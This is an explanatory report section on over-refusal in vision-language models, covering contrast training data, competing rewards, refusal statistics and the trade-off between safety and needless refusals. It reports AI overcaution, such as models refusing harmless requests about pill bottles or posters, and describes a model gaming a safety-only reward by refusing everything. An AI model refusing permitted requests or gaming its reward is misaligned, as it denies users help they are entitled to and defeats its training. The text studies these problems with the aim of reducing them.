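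The matched examples worked much better than a far larger amount of ordinary data, though they made the model slightly less safe. The comparison probably exaggerates their advantage, because a recipe that makes a model refuse nearly every math problem is clearly too strong.

Contrast pairs with images also helped. As Wu and colleagues increased their preference data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, Qwen2-VL-7B's over-refusal rate rose from 4.1% to 8.9%. It fell to 6.3% with the full dataset, while the safety score kept rising slightly. Removing the image pairs worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal.

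Adding ordinary data is easy and helps preserve general skill, but this data contains few examples near the boundary between harmless and harmful. It can also dilute the safety data. In HoliSafe's half-and-half mixture, a small drop in refusals came with a larger rise in harmful answers. Training a model on its own answers avoids some of the damage from copying a teacher, but it can't correct a model that already misreads anti-violence posters.

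A model rewarded only for being safe can get the maximum reward by refusing everything. To address this, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses separate rewards for safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. It also rewards the model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning before it gives a safe answer. This last reward worked only when it covered the reasoning alone. When it covered the whole output, the model became less helpful on harmless prompts.

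Their 1.5-billion-parameter text model had the best balance of safety and refusals among open models of similar size. But its reasoning can contain harmful material, so a developer would need to hide that reasoning from users. *SAVeR²* (2026) takes a less risky approach and rewards the model for explaining why a request that only looks harmful is safe, then answering it.

Separate rewards still depend on the choice of harmless prompts. If they are all ordinary chart questions, the helpfulness reward teaches the model little about posters and pill bottles. Contrast examples are therefore a sensible starting point with any training method.

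### How much over-refusal is acceptable?

Some over-refusal is worth accepting because a needless refusal may waste a minute of a user's time, while a harmful answer can help someone injure another person. A model that can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones has to make some errors, and a cautious developer can choose to err toward refusal.

The trade-off between stopping unsafe requests and needlessly refusing borderline ones depends on how common each kind is. In the VLSU test, the harmless instruction made Gemini 1.5 refuse 369 more of every 1,000 unsafe requests and 520 more of every 1,000 borderline ones. If users sent ten borderline requests for every unsafe one, the model would needlessly refuse about 14 more borderline requests for each additional unsafe request it stopped. That may be acceptable when the refusals prevent a poisoning, but not when they only prevent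 a rude joke.

Needless refusals also hurt some users more than others. Nurses, teachers and content moderators often have good reasons to ask about disturbing images, and a blind person may have no other quick way to check a pill bottle. *Safe in Its Own Words* warns that excessive refusal can harm accessibility and users' trust. A refusal can also be dangerous if the user needed a warning.

Many needless refusals don't make a model safer. The self-guided LLaVA-CoT had a lower attack success rate than the teacher-trained version and also refused fewer harmless requests. Developers should therefore try to improve a model's judgment before they accept more refusals for the sake of safety.

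Models can also do the harmless part of a task and warn about the rest, but few do this reliably. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models on describing images that contained written harmful instructions. The ideal response described the image and warned about the text without repeating dangerous details. GPT-5-Nano gave this response most often, 12.9% of the time. GPT-5 simply answered 97.2% of the time, while GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time.

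That standard won't suit every user, since a moderator may need the exact words. A developer could set a strict threshold for the few subjects where a mistake could kill people, and train the model to give careful answers on other subjects.
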